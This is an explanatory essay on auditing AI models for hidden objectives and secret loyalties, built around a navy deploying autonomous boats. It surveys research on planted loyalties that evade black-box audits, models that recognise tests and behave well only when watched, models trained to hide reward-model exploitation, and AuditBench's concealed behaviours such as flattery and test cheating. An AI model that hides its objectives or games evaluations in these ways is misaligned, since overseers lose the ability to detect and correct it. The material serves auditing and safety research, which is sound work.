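When the auditors knew only that a model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, they detected it 0 percent of the time. The rate was still 0 percent when they knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty but not whom it favored. This is understandable, since it is difficult to pose as a politician's extreme supporter without knowing which politician. Once they knew the name, the best method detected the loyalty in 17 percent of responses from one of the models, and several methods still found nothing.

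Petri, an automated auditor that holds its own conversations with a model, did little better. It could not reliably distinguish the disloyal models from ordinary ones until it had both the name and the activating condition. Even then, the smallest ordinary model gave loyal-looking responses in 70 percent of audits, compared with 40 percent for its disloyal counterpart.

By the 3/*n* rule, zero detections in 30 responses are compatible with a detection rate of up to about 10 percent. So the clean audits were weak evidence even about the auditors' own prompts, and they provided no evidence about the conversations in which the same models were disloyal 70 percent of the time.

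Lamerton and Roger suggest that auditors could test every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition, but they expect this to be too expensive for a broad search. Testing 200 possible beneficiaries under 500 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take two million conversations. If a contractor had made the boats loyal to a tanker company, the navy could detect this only if it included that company in its list and thought to test what the boats do when the company's tankers are in danger and headquarters is out of reach.

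Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model read 100 random conversations from the training data and rate how concerning each was. When one in eight conversations was tainted, five of the seven with the highest rating were tainted. When one in sixteen was tainted, it was three of five, and when one in 32 was, it was one of three. These counts are small, and the top rating probably missed more than half of the tainted conversations in the first case, since a random hundred would have contained about a dozen. Still, finding even one tainted conversation is enough to justify an investigation.

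However, a navy that buys a finished model may have no access to its training data, and the contractor who tampered with the model could hand over a clean dataset. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might craft training data that passes the screening.

They tried no white-box method, though they think one might succeed where theirs failed, and in other experiments auditors have uncovered hidden objectives by using a model's internals. Their results also may not extend to the much larger models that a navy would use. A larger model might be better at concealing a loyalty, or it might be easier to catch. They tested three sizes, but the activation rate was nearly the same in all three, so the results give little evidence either way.

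Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar problem with missiles. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement, one that would reveal a harmful outcome before it happens and satisfy any trained expert.

### When a model recognizes a test

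The loyal models in that experiment behaved normally because the condition was absent, so they did not need to notice the audit. Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being evaluated, can spoil a test even when the evaluators have staged the right situation.

Researchers who simulate wars have dealt with this in opposite ways. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* presents its crisis as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. The game framing produced answers, but a model's willingness to destroy an imaginary country in a board game may have little to do with what it would do in a war.

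Test awareness could make a model look worse than it is. League and Dawson observe that human players in wargames have an unrealistically strong bias toward action, and models trained on a lot of writing about games may share it. But the admiral has more reason to worry about a model that stands down promptly in every exercise because it recognizes that it is in one. Models that would escape detection this way include the "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when a violation would probably be discovered.

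Researchers can look in a model's activations for a representation of being in a test, since asking the model may not reveal it. They tell the model in one prompt that it is in a test and in another that it is talking to a real user, and record the activations for both. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gives a direction, *d*, that ideally captures only the difference between a test and reality. While the model processes the evaluation, the researchers replace each relevant activation pattern *h* with *h* − *αd*, where *α* sets the strength of the steering. If this works, the model handles the evaluation as if it were real.

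Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at first found the model to be 0 percent misaligned, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). But the model was far better than its predecessors at recognizing when it was in a test. After the researchers subtracted the direction associated with this recognition, it no longer seemed to think it was being tested, and they could resume evaluating it.

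Nanda, whose own interpretability team is at Google DeepMind, was impressed that such a crude method had worked after years of more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models had produced little of practical use. His team also found that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. But simple probes and steering did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, as they do with test awareness.

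Suppose the navy tries this in port. It orders the boats to stand down during an exercise, and they comply. When it repeats the exercise with test awareness suppressed, they keep firing. Perhaps the model obeys only when it thinks somebody is testing it. But the direction subtracted to suppress test awareness may also have contained something else, because prompts about tests probably differ from prompts about real users in tone and in how artificial they sound. Subtracting it might have removed some of the model's caution or disrupted its processing. The navy can check by subtracting random directions of the same size instead. If the boats still keep firing, test awareness is probably not the explanation.

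A stand-down by the steered boats would be good news only if the steering worked. The model may have stopped mentioning the test while still representing it in some other way. Researchers could look for this with a probe trained on different prompts, although the probe could miss it too.

The steered model may also not be equivalent to the one the navy will deploy. Its weights are the same, but nobody will be subtracting anything from the deployed model's activations in the strait. The argument for steering is that a model in a real war should represent the war as real, and steering tries to produce that state in port. To the extent that it succeeds, the steered model in an exercise is a better stand-in for the deployed model than the unsteered one, which represents the exercise as a test. But the subtraction may push the activations into a pattern that no real situation would produce, and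 the navy would then be studying a state that the deployed model never enters.

The boats face real situations on routine patrols, so the navy could record the model's activations there and compare them with those from exercises. If steering moves the exercise activations closer to the patrol activations, and the steered model also behaves normally on ordinary tasks, the results of the steered exercises deserve more trust. However, patrols differ from war, and there are no wartime activations to compare with.

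It could also leave the steering on permanently, so that it deployed the same system it tested. It would then have to repeat all its other tests, because steering can affect abilities unrelated to test awareness. The boats would also become worse at recognizing real exercises, which is dangerous when the "enemy" ships in an exercise belong to their own navy.

In the strait, the model could make the opposite mistake and take a real order for a test. A message that arrives after hours of jamming, with valid codes and an order to fire on ships from a neutral country, looks a lot like something an evaluator would make up. The model might then refuse because it expected the evaluators to want a refusal, or fire because it thought no one could get hurt. Researchers could study this in port by adding the direction instead of subtracting it. They would learn what the model does when it believes it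 is in a test, but not whether it will believe that when a real order arrives.

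## The argument from internal evidence, premise by premise

Steering a model in port teaches researchers about the model in port. To conclude anything about the strait, they need an argument with four premises:

1. The model's disposition to obey or to defect already has a stable basis inside the model.
2. The researchers' instruments can read it.
3. The reading means the same thing in the untested situation as it did where the researchers learned to interpret it.
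4. The search is thorough enough that finding nothing counts as evidence.

People want an argument from internal evidence because a deceptive model can pass a behavioral test. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares looking for deceit by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists. He grants that the answers may be worth something but thinks they are obviously unreliable. A model can presumably give a false answer more easily than it can fake the computation that produces the answer.

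### Whether there is a disposition to find

The model's weights stay fixed once the boats leave port, so if the boats fire on the column, the cause will be those weights and the model's inputs, such as the message, the sensor readings and the log of the past three days. A loyalty that a contractor trained into the model is already in the weights, even if it has no effect for two years.

Models also seem to form something like plans before they act. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers traced how a model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which then led to "Austin". The researchers also found a model planning rhymes ahead when it wrote poetry. On the AITEC podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams discussed whether language models have representations that resemble intentions, based on whether they direct action, support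 planning and involve commitment. Williams thinks current models have representations that resemble intentions in some respects but not in others. Commitment matters here because a plan that the model drops as soon as the situation changes is a poor guide to what it will do later.

The order to fire on a recently neutral country's ships is a hard case for this premise. The model has no stored answer, so it has to reason for some hundreds of steps before it settles on firing or holding fire. The weights determine how that reasoning runs, but finding out the answer requires running it, and some of the inputs won't exist until the third day of the war. There may not even be a single answer, since models in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues often answered the same prompt differently.

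One reply is that reasoning about a new order draws on old tendencies. The model already gives some weight to valid codes and some to sparing neutral ships, and researchers can measure both in port. Superiors predict officers' behavior from their character in much the same way, without assuming the officers have already decided about every possible order. This reply is fair, but if deference to headquarters and care for neutrals never conflicted in the exercises, nobody has learned which is stronger, and the admiral needs to know that. The premise therefore looks solid for a planted loyalty but much weaker for obedience to a new kind of order.

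### Whether instruments can read it

By 2025, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and was using other AI systems to label features. The researchers could also alter features. When they amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

The tools have improved since then. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text, and some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each and mostly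 discards the clusters that give poor readings. This version more reliably brings out the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. It also filters out readings that look spurious, which is sensible in research, but an auditor checking for sabotage would have to be sure that a strange reading was noise before discarding it.

The instruments may miss most of a model's concepts. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case 30 million would be 3 percent at most. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, measured the loss by its effect on the model's predictions. When researchers replace the activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the predictions usually become much worse, about as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. This result is for the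 best autoencoders of 2024, and the exact figure depends on an extrapolation that is hard to do well. Still, the reconstruction could easily leave out a feature that influences whether the boats fire.

Some newer tools translate activations into sentences, which are much easier to use but perhaps too easy to believe. An admiral who read "the model intends to comply" might not ask how the tool produced that sentence. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that the translator can hallucinate the thoughts researchers are trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the explanation.

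*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) concluded that years of effort to reverse-engineer models had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. That conclusion is harder to maintain now. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has invested heavily in investigating real incidents, including cyberattacks that AI systems carried out on real targets, and that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

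An instrument can also be useful without reading everything, as long as it can read the representation researchers are looking for. Nanda gave an encouraging example to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast about AI risk. When users trick a model into helping with a harmful request, the model often still represents the request as harmful, and a simple probe can detect this even though the model's behavior doesn't show it.

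### A label that worked in port

Suppose researchers find a feature that is active for nearly every forged order in the exercises and almost never for a genuine one, and they label it "forged". But the exercise staff made every forged order contradict the morning's briefing, so the feature may respond to any order that contradicts the briefing, and nobody in port could tell whether it does. If it does, then in the strait a genuine order to attack a former neutral would activate the feature, and a forged order to carry on patrolling would not.

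There is reason to hope that labels for a model's internal representations will usually stay accurate in new situations. Anthropic's researchers found that a model shares concepts across languages, so at least some of its representations are more general than the examples used to find them. Nanda's team tested its probes for harmful requests on tricks that were not in the training data because, as Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a probe that works only on familiar tricks is basically useless.

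Researchers can do the same with the "forged" feature by writing forged orders that fit the briefing and genuine orders that contradict it, then checking which kind activates the feature. This would show whether the feature responds to forgery or to surprise, but only if somebody thought to test for that confusion. The feature might also be confused with jamming, the number of days since the last contact, or something about real war that nobody in the exercise has noticed. The difficulty of making trials representative therefore limits the interpretation of the feature, as it limits behavioral testing.

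A weaker version of the argument may hold. A model probably uses the same few representations in many situations, so researchers could learn more from a hundred well-chosen tests of a label than from a hundred tests of behavior. Engineers could also measure how far new activations are from those they recorded in port, and distrust the labels when the distance is large. But the distance would probably be large when the admiral most wants to know whether the model will obey.

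### What it takes for silence to count

Finding one flaw is enough reason to keep the boats in port, even if the auditors understand little about the rest of the model. But an audit that finds no flaws is a reason to trust the model only if the auditors would probably have found any that existed.

Interpretability does have an advantage over behavioral testing here. A white-box auditor has all the weights, including any that affect the model's behavior only when a favored company's tankers are in danger, and can look for traces of a loyalty without first triggering it. The black-box auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment had to trigger the loyalty before they could detect it.

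But the auditors still have to recognize a flaw when they see one. Suppose they list 200 governments, companies and political movements and search for signs that the model favors any of them. They could miss that the contractor's chief engineer has trained it to protect ships insured by a cousin's firm, which is not on the list. Or suppose nobody has tampered with the model, but it has learned to treat ships that switch off their transponders as hostile. This is dangerous in a strait where merchant captains may switch theirs off out of fear. An audit for loyalties would pass this second model, correctly, because the flaw is not a loyalty.

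Sparse autoencoders help because they don't need a list of concepts to look for, but somebody still has to notice the one odd feature among millions, if the autoencoder captured it at all. Researchers once hoped to understand so much of a model that the remainder would be too small to hide deception. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he no longer expects this.

A search can be incomplete and still be worth something, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden flaw. Let *m* be the audit's miss rate and *f* its false positive rate. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a flaw becomes

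*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

If the prior probability of a flaw is 5 percent, and an audit misses 42 percent of flaws and never raises a false alarm, then the probability of a flaw after the audit finds none is (0.05 × 0.42) / (0.05 × 0.42 + 0.95) = 0.021 / 0.971, or about 2.2 percent. The risk has fallen from one in 20 to about one in 46. That is a real gain for perhaps a few weeks' work, but few admirals would let the system control a strait on that basis.

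With the same prior, the miss rate would have to be about 2 in 100,000 to bring the probability down to one in a million. To demonstrate that rate under the 3/*n* rule, the auditors would have to test about 150,000 model organisms (models trained to have a known flaw) and catch the flaw in every one. The flaws would also have to resemble the ones that real adversaries plant.

A seemingly easier alternative is to repeat the audit. Thirteen clean audits in a row would be enough if each missed flaws independently, but auditors share tools and tend to have the same blind spots. If just 1 percent of flaws are of a kind that every available method misses, no number of clean audits can push the probability that a flaw remains below about one in 1,900.

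False alarms hardly change the conclusion from a clean audit. A false positive rate of 10 percent raises the chance that the model is flawed from 2.2 to 2.4 percent. False alarms matter much more when the audit flags a model, which would then have only about a 23 percent chance of being flawed. The navy would need to investigate further before it scrapped the model or accused the contractor.

The 5 percent starting estimate has the least support of any number in the example. Nobody has a record of how often military models have hidden flaws, and a navy that distrusts its contractor might reasonably start at 20 percent. The same clean audit would then lower the estimate to 9.5 percent.

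The miss rate is also less reliable when there is an adversary. People can defeat detectors, and theoretical results show that some planted flaws may be undetectable. A miss rate measured on flaws that nobody tried to hide is therefore a best case. Nanda made a similar point about probes to 80,000 Hours, saying that it is very hard to get good numbers on how well they work because few people have yet had the chance to try to beat them.

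### Inspecting the model while it fights

So far the inspection has taken place in port. Engineers could instead install a probe on the boats to read the model's activations as it processes the actual message. Probes take little enough compute to run all the time. Nanda considers this essential for monitoring, since a monitor that doubled the cost of running a model would be hard to sell.

Running the probe during deployment removes much of the difficulty with the first premise. The probe can catch an intention to defect that formed two seconds ago, even if the disposition didn't exist in port. Nobody has to stage the situation, because it is real. However, the labels still come from port, and the "forged" feature would be as misleading on the boat as it was in the laboratory.

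Monitors of this kind may soon become more necessary. A simple alternative has been to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but Lindsey reports that this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the model in the strait reasons about the order mostly internally, its written reasoning may contain little that a monitor could catch.

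The difficulty is deciding how to respond to a warning. An audit in port can take months and at worst delays the deployment, but a warning in the strait may come seconds before the boats fire. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that people in machine-speed systems will defer too much to AI recommendations, bundle decisions or change settings without permission, leaving at best an illusion of human control. The officers it describes can at least see the warning, whereas nobody ashore would see this one with the link jammed.

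The boats would have to respond automatically, and the obvious response is to hold fire until somebody can check. Like a lock on a weapon, the probe would then help prevent wrong attacks but could also block right ones, which is the always/never dilemma again. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of sound decisions and the war brings 1,000 valid orders to fire. The boats would hold fire on about ten of them, possibly including the one that mattered. An enemy who learned what sets off the monitor could disarm the boats without stealing any codes.

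A monitor would probably be more useful on long missions with occasional contact, where it could save suspicious activations for engineers to examine later. Their findings would add to the evidence for the next deployment, even if they came too late for the current one.

### What Amodei and Nanda expect

In 2025, Amodei wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be very likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He was confident that it would arrive within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI would arrive sooner. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027.

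Catching "most" flaws is a sensible goal for a company that can fix a model and release it again, but it is a rather low bar for the admiral. With the same 5 percent prior, a clean result from an audit that caught 90 percent of flaws and raised no false alarms would still leave a one in 190 chance of a hidden flaw.

Nanda had once shared much of the ambition. By the time of his 2025 interview, he thought interpretability had produced useful tools but would not provide the robust guarantees some people wanted. He didn't think anything else would either, and compared this to wanting a guarantee that a particular human will never betray you. He now thought the field had a high chance of helping moderately, rather than a low chance of helping enormously. In December 2025 his team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which favors working directly on practical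 safety problems and measuring the results.

Armed forces might find the comparison with a human less discouraging than it sounds, because they have never had a guarantee about an officer. They have managed with screening, divided authority and the fact that one officer's betrayal doesn't usually involve the others. They lose that last protection if every boat runs the same model.

Amodei's position has been a little less clear since then. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview he gave in January 2026, he called mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of models, the only reliable path to safe and controllable AI. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees.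 His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, says the risk of losing control of a model depends on how well people can look inside it, how carefully they train it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. This is closer to Nanda's view than "the only reliable path" suggests.

Anthropic's research has moved in the same direction. Lindsey wrote on December 3, 2026 that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding neural networks fully, but over the past year had shifted substantially toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

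This convergence is better news for the admiral about flaws that people already know to look for than about other flaws. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging research by measurable results crowds out understanding. That may be too pessimistic, since much of what the field now understands came from trying to solve practical problems. But a team that measures itself on known flaws will tend to get better at finding those, and the value of a clean audit depends on how well it covers the others.

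### Intentions or conduct

In *Why having 'humans in the loop' in an AI war is an illusion*, cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz argues that a human who approves a strike is little protection when there is an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what the human can understand before the strike. He proposes that armed forces study what their AI systems intend, using interpretability research and methods that scientists developed to study intention in people.

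One objection is that AI models may have nothing that deserves to be called an intention. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, criticizes the AI industry for reading intentions into whatever its models do. His examples include a former Anthropic researcher who believes that the models that hacked the company Hugging Face in 2026 did so as part of a strategy to understand how they would be graded. Even Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), who offer formal definitions of intention for AI agents in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted.

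Another objection, a practical one, is that an officer who launches a cruise missile needs to know how accurate it is, when it fails and what the rules allow, but not how its guidance software works. On this view, a navy should measure a model's conduct on realistic tasks, publish the error rates and hold commanders responsible for deploying it. For example, a preliminary military investigation blamed outdated intelligence for the American strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 and killed more than a hundred children. Whatever part AI played, a routine check on the age of the data might have found the old database entry, but a search for hidden intentions would not have.

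Lawyers have long dealt with intent without looking inside anyone's head. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that courts routinely infer or impute intent, because its legal purpose is to allocate blame and manage risk. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) treats an AI system's intentionality as a profile of its behavior, divided into levels so that people can decide how much autonomy to give it. Both approaches suit a tribunal or a regulator. But a court infers intent from what someone has already done, while the admiral has to judge boats that haven't yet acted.

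The conduct-only view is right about Minab and about most of a targeting system's routine work. It is much weaker on the message in the strait, because a situation that has never occurred has no error rate, and a model that behaves well because it expects misbehavior to be caught will also have an excellent record. Maoz is right that evidence from inside the model would help there. Whether that evidence improves predictions seems more important than whether what it reveals should be called an intention.

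An experiment could test whether internal evidence improves predictions of a model's behavior. One team would get the model's full record of conduct, and another would get the same record plus access to the model's activations. Both would then predict what the model will do in situations that neither has seen. If the second team does no better across many models, the internal evidence adds little. If it does clearly better, and its lead grows as the situations become stranger, the navy would have some reason to extrapolate to the strait. However, the experiment could only include situations that someone had managed to stage.

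## Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers have run a version of this experiment for one kind of flaw, a hidden objective. They trained a model to have one and gave it to auditors who didn't know what it was. Only some of the auditors could read the model's activations, so comparing the two groups' success rates shows how much the internal evidence adds.

### What auditors do

Auditors of the boats' model would start with the model itself and perhaps a sample of its training data. They would question it, run it through exercises and note anything odd. Suppose it keeps proposing patrol routes that pass close to one company's tankers. A contractor may have made it loyal to that company, or the tankers may simply have been on those routes in most of the exercises it learned from. If the model is loyal, its routes should follow the tankers when they move, whereas a learned habit should leave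 the routes where they are. The auditors test predictions like these with whatever access they have, then report which objective they think the model has.

In a real audit, nobody can check the auditor's report against a known answer. To measure how well audits work, researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws, and have a grader compare the report with those flaws. Standards for success vary widely between studies, with some requiring the auditor to explain the cause of a behavior and others accepting one correct guess out of ten.

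### The 2025 auditing game

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing these errors, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. Because the behaviors have nothing in common except that the model had learned that reward models score them highly, this is good evidence that it had acquired the objective of getting high scores from reward models, and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to reveal this objective.

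Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After a period of free exploration, each team received one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviors with the same cause. The three teams that could search a sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could not, failed. Each successful team made its breakthrough when it found the small set of documents about reward-model errors. It could then read the list of behaviors in the documents or ask the model for all its information on the subject.

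The teams found those documents in several ways. When they asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they started its answer with text worded as a private note about what to avoid mentioning, it sometimes went on to name reward models. The fastest successful audit took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder.

### Searching with a sparse autoencoder

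Let *h* be the list of activations at one layer of the model. A sparse autoencoder first computes a much longer list, *f* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *f* is the strength of one feature. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features, as *ĥ* = *Df* + *c*. In a common version, training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimize

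‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

over a very large number of activations. The first term penalizes lost information. The second penalizes having many features active at once, and *λ* sets how heavily. If *λ* is zero, the autoencoder can rebuild *h* from any jumble of features, and there is no reason for a single one to mean anything. If *λ* is too large, it drops details that may matter.

The autoencoder learns its features without human labels. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common. To search for an objective, they run the model on a prompt, list the active features and read the passages for each. The researcher who won in 90 minutes used prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and found a feature whose passages were about errors in reward models.

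Marks and colleagues found the incriminating documents just as effectively by entering the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. The prompt and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving, so the researcher didn't need to look inside the model to find them, even though the original result had seemed to reveal information the model was withholding.

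The autoencoder did better on a harder version of the problem. An auditor might notice chocolate in an omelette recipe and want to know why it is there. Searching the training data for the recipe only turns up more recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe are about reward-model errors. Marks and colleagues switched these features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate. A search of the data can't provide this causal evidence. Even so, Marks and colleagues were careful not to conclude that interpretability helps audits in practice.

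The autoencoder succeeded partly because its training data included the made-up documents. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same model to an AI auditor. According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, the auditor could succeed with an autoencoder trained on those documents but failed with one trained on text without them. This matters for the navy because a contractor who withholds the training data is unlikely to supply an autoencoder trained on it.

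One result points the other way. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Using a public autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents, they found a feature that was active when the model exploited quite different errors, for example by adding needless decimal places or telling users to vote. The feature was also active on the documents themselves, but it responded to chemistry and other technical text too, so an auditor who didn't know the objective might well have dismissed it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, so nobody knows whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

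The replication also shows that some black-box methods are fragile. In the original game, auditors could sometimes uncover the hidden objective by having the model write in a voice other than the assistant's. The model revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2 percent of samples when it played the user, and in 11.4 percent when it continued a third-person description of the assistant. In the replication, both rates were close to zero, even though the training against confession had not included either method. A small follow-up on the open-source model, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, found 43 features whose activity differed between answers that concealed the objective and answers that confessed it. Some came from the training, but others were ordinary language patterns that the training had amplified.

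### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with an AI investigator that can start fresh each time, and gives it 56 models to audit. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or opposing AI regulation.

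The researchers planted each behavior by training some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the behavior had appeared. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that concealed the behavior or by using a method called KTO, which also penalized answers that admitted it. With fourteen behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of training models not to confess, the researchers produced 56 models.

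The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of its runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 percent. With this tool, a second model writes up to 100 varied text openings, and the audited model continues them without the usual chat format. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

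White-box tools helped only on the easier models. The table gives their average effect on the success rate, compared with ordinary chat.

| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned to hide it | Effect of white-box tools (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | +0.9 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 |

Activation oracles, which give written answers to questions about a model's activations, were among the best white-box tools. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Steering the models toward honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent, because the steered models often reported flaws they didn't have.

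The best tool's 58 percent average combines two very different success rates. It succeeded in about 85 percent of runs on models that had learned from documents. Those were half of the models, so it must have succeeded in only about 31 percent of runs on the other half, which had learned from demonstrations. A contractor who wanted the boats to favor certain tankers could easily train them on demonstrations. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model has a 5 percent chance of having a hidden flaw. If an audit misses 69 percent of flaws and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to 3.5 percent.

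AuditBench can't measure how often an audit would raise a false alarm, because every model in it had a hidden behavior. The investigator also got ten guesses per run, at least nine of which would usually be wrong. Allowing ten guesses is a reasonable way to compare tools, but a navy that received ten suspicions about its model would still have to work out which, if any, was true.

### A loyalty to Russia

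The behavior closest to the navy's problem is a secret loyalty, here a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviors that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out. Flattery, by contrast, appears in nearly every answer, and the investigator reliably found it just by chatting.

The loyalty is also a less independent test of the tools than most of the other behaviors. Before the main experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models, including two of the four with the loyalty. If a tool did well on those two, some of its success may be due to the tuning.

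Another AuditBench behavior is closer in structure to the narrow loyalties that black-box audits mostly missed in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the investigator find this. A likely reason is that several of these tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, which were unlikely to trigger the favoritism.

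The investigator succeeded by having the model write the user's messages in many different settings. The model wrote users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, because its training had included many of them. The investigator then compared how the model treated researchers from different laboratories, and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The navy could try this by having the boats' model write the orders and sensor reports it expects to receive. If one company's tankers kept appearing in them, the navy would have good reason to check how the model treats those tankers.

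### Evidence the investigator could not use

An investigator can fail to use the right evidence even when a tool reveals it. One of the hidden behaviors was cheating on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature very close to this behavior, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for the cheating. In another case, the investigator read summaries that plainly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation, but concluded that the model was a flatterer.

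Checking a hypothesis about a model's hidden objective is much easier than thinking of it. A feature for programming formats looks like strong evidence to somebody who already knows the objective, but it is one of many plausible features to somebody who doesn't. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools whose output scored well against the known objective often made no difference to the investigator.

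The investigator also neglected some tools and relied too heavily on others. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never used it. When it had summaries from Petri, the automated auditor that Lamerton and Roger also used, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them. In half of those runs, it pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behavior. Its success rate fell to 30.9 percent.

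A stronger investigator would probably use more of the evidence, and much stronger ones now exist. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Internal tools did help in one exceptional case, an easier model that opposed AI regulation. The investigator found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with the sparse autoencoder and in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with the best black-box tools.

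### Activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations into the oracle's prompt at placeholder positions, next to a question in plain language. They train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as which words came just before or after the activation, or what instructions the model had received. An auditor can then ask a question whose answer nobody knows, such as whether the model favors one of the ships in its input.

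The question suggests an answer, so an oracle that has learned to give plausible replies may guess from the wording and make little use of the activations. It also gives little warning when it is guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found that the uncertainty in an oracle's own activations doesn't show up in the confidence it states.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid the question in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one. A sparse autoencoder is trained in much the same way, but it represents the activation as a list of features instead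 of a paragraph of text. The rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals.

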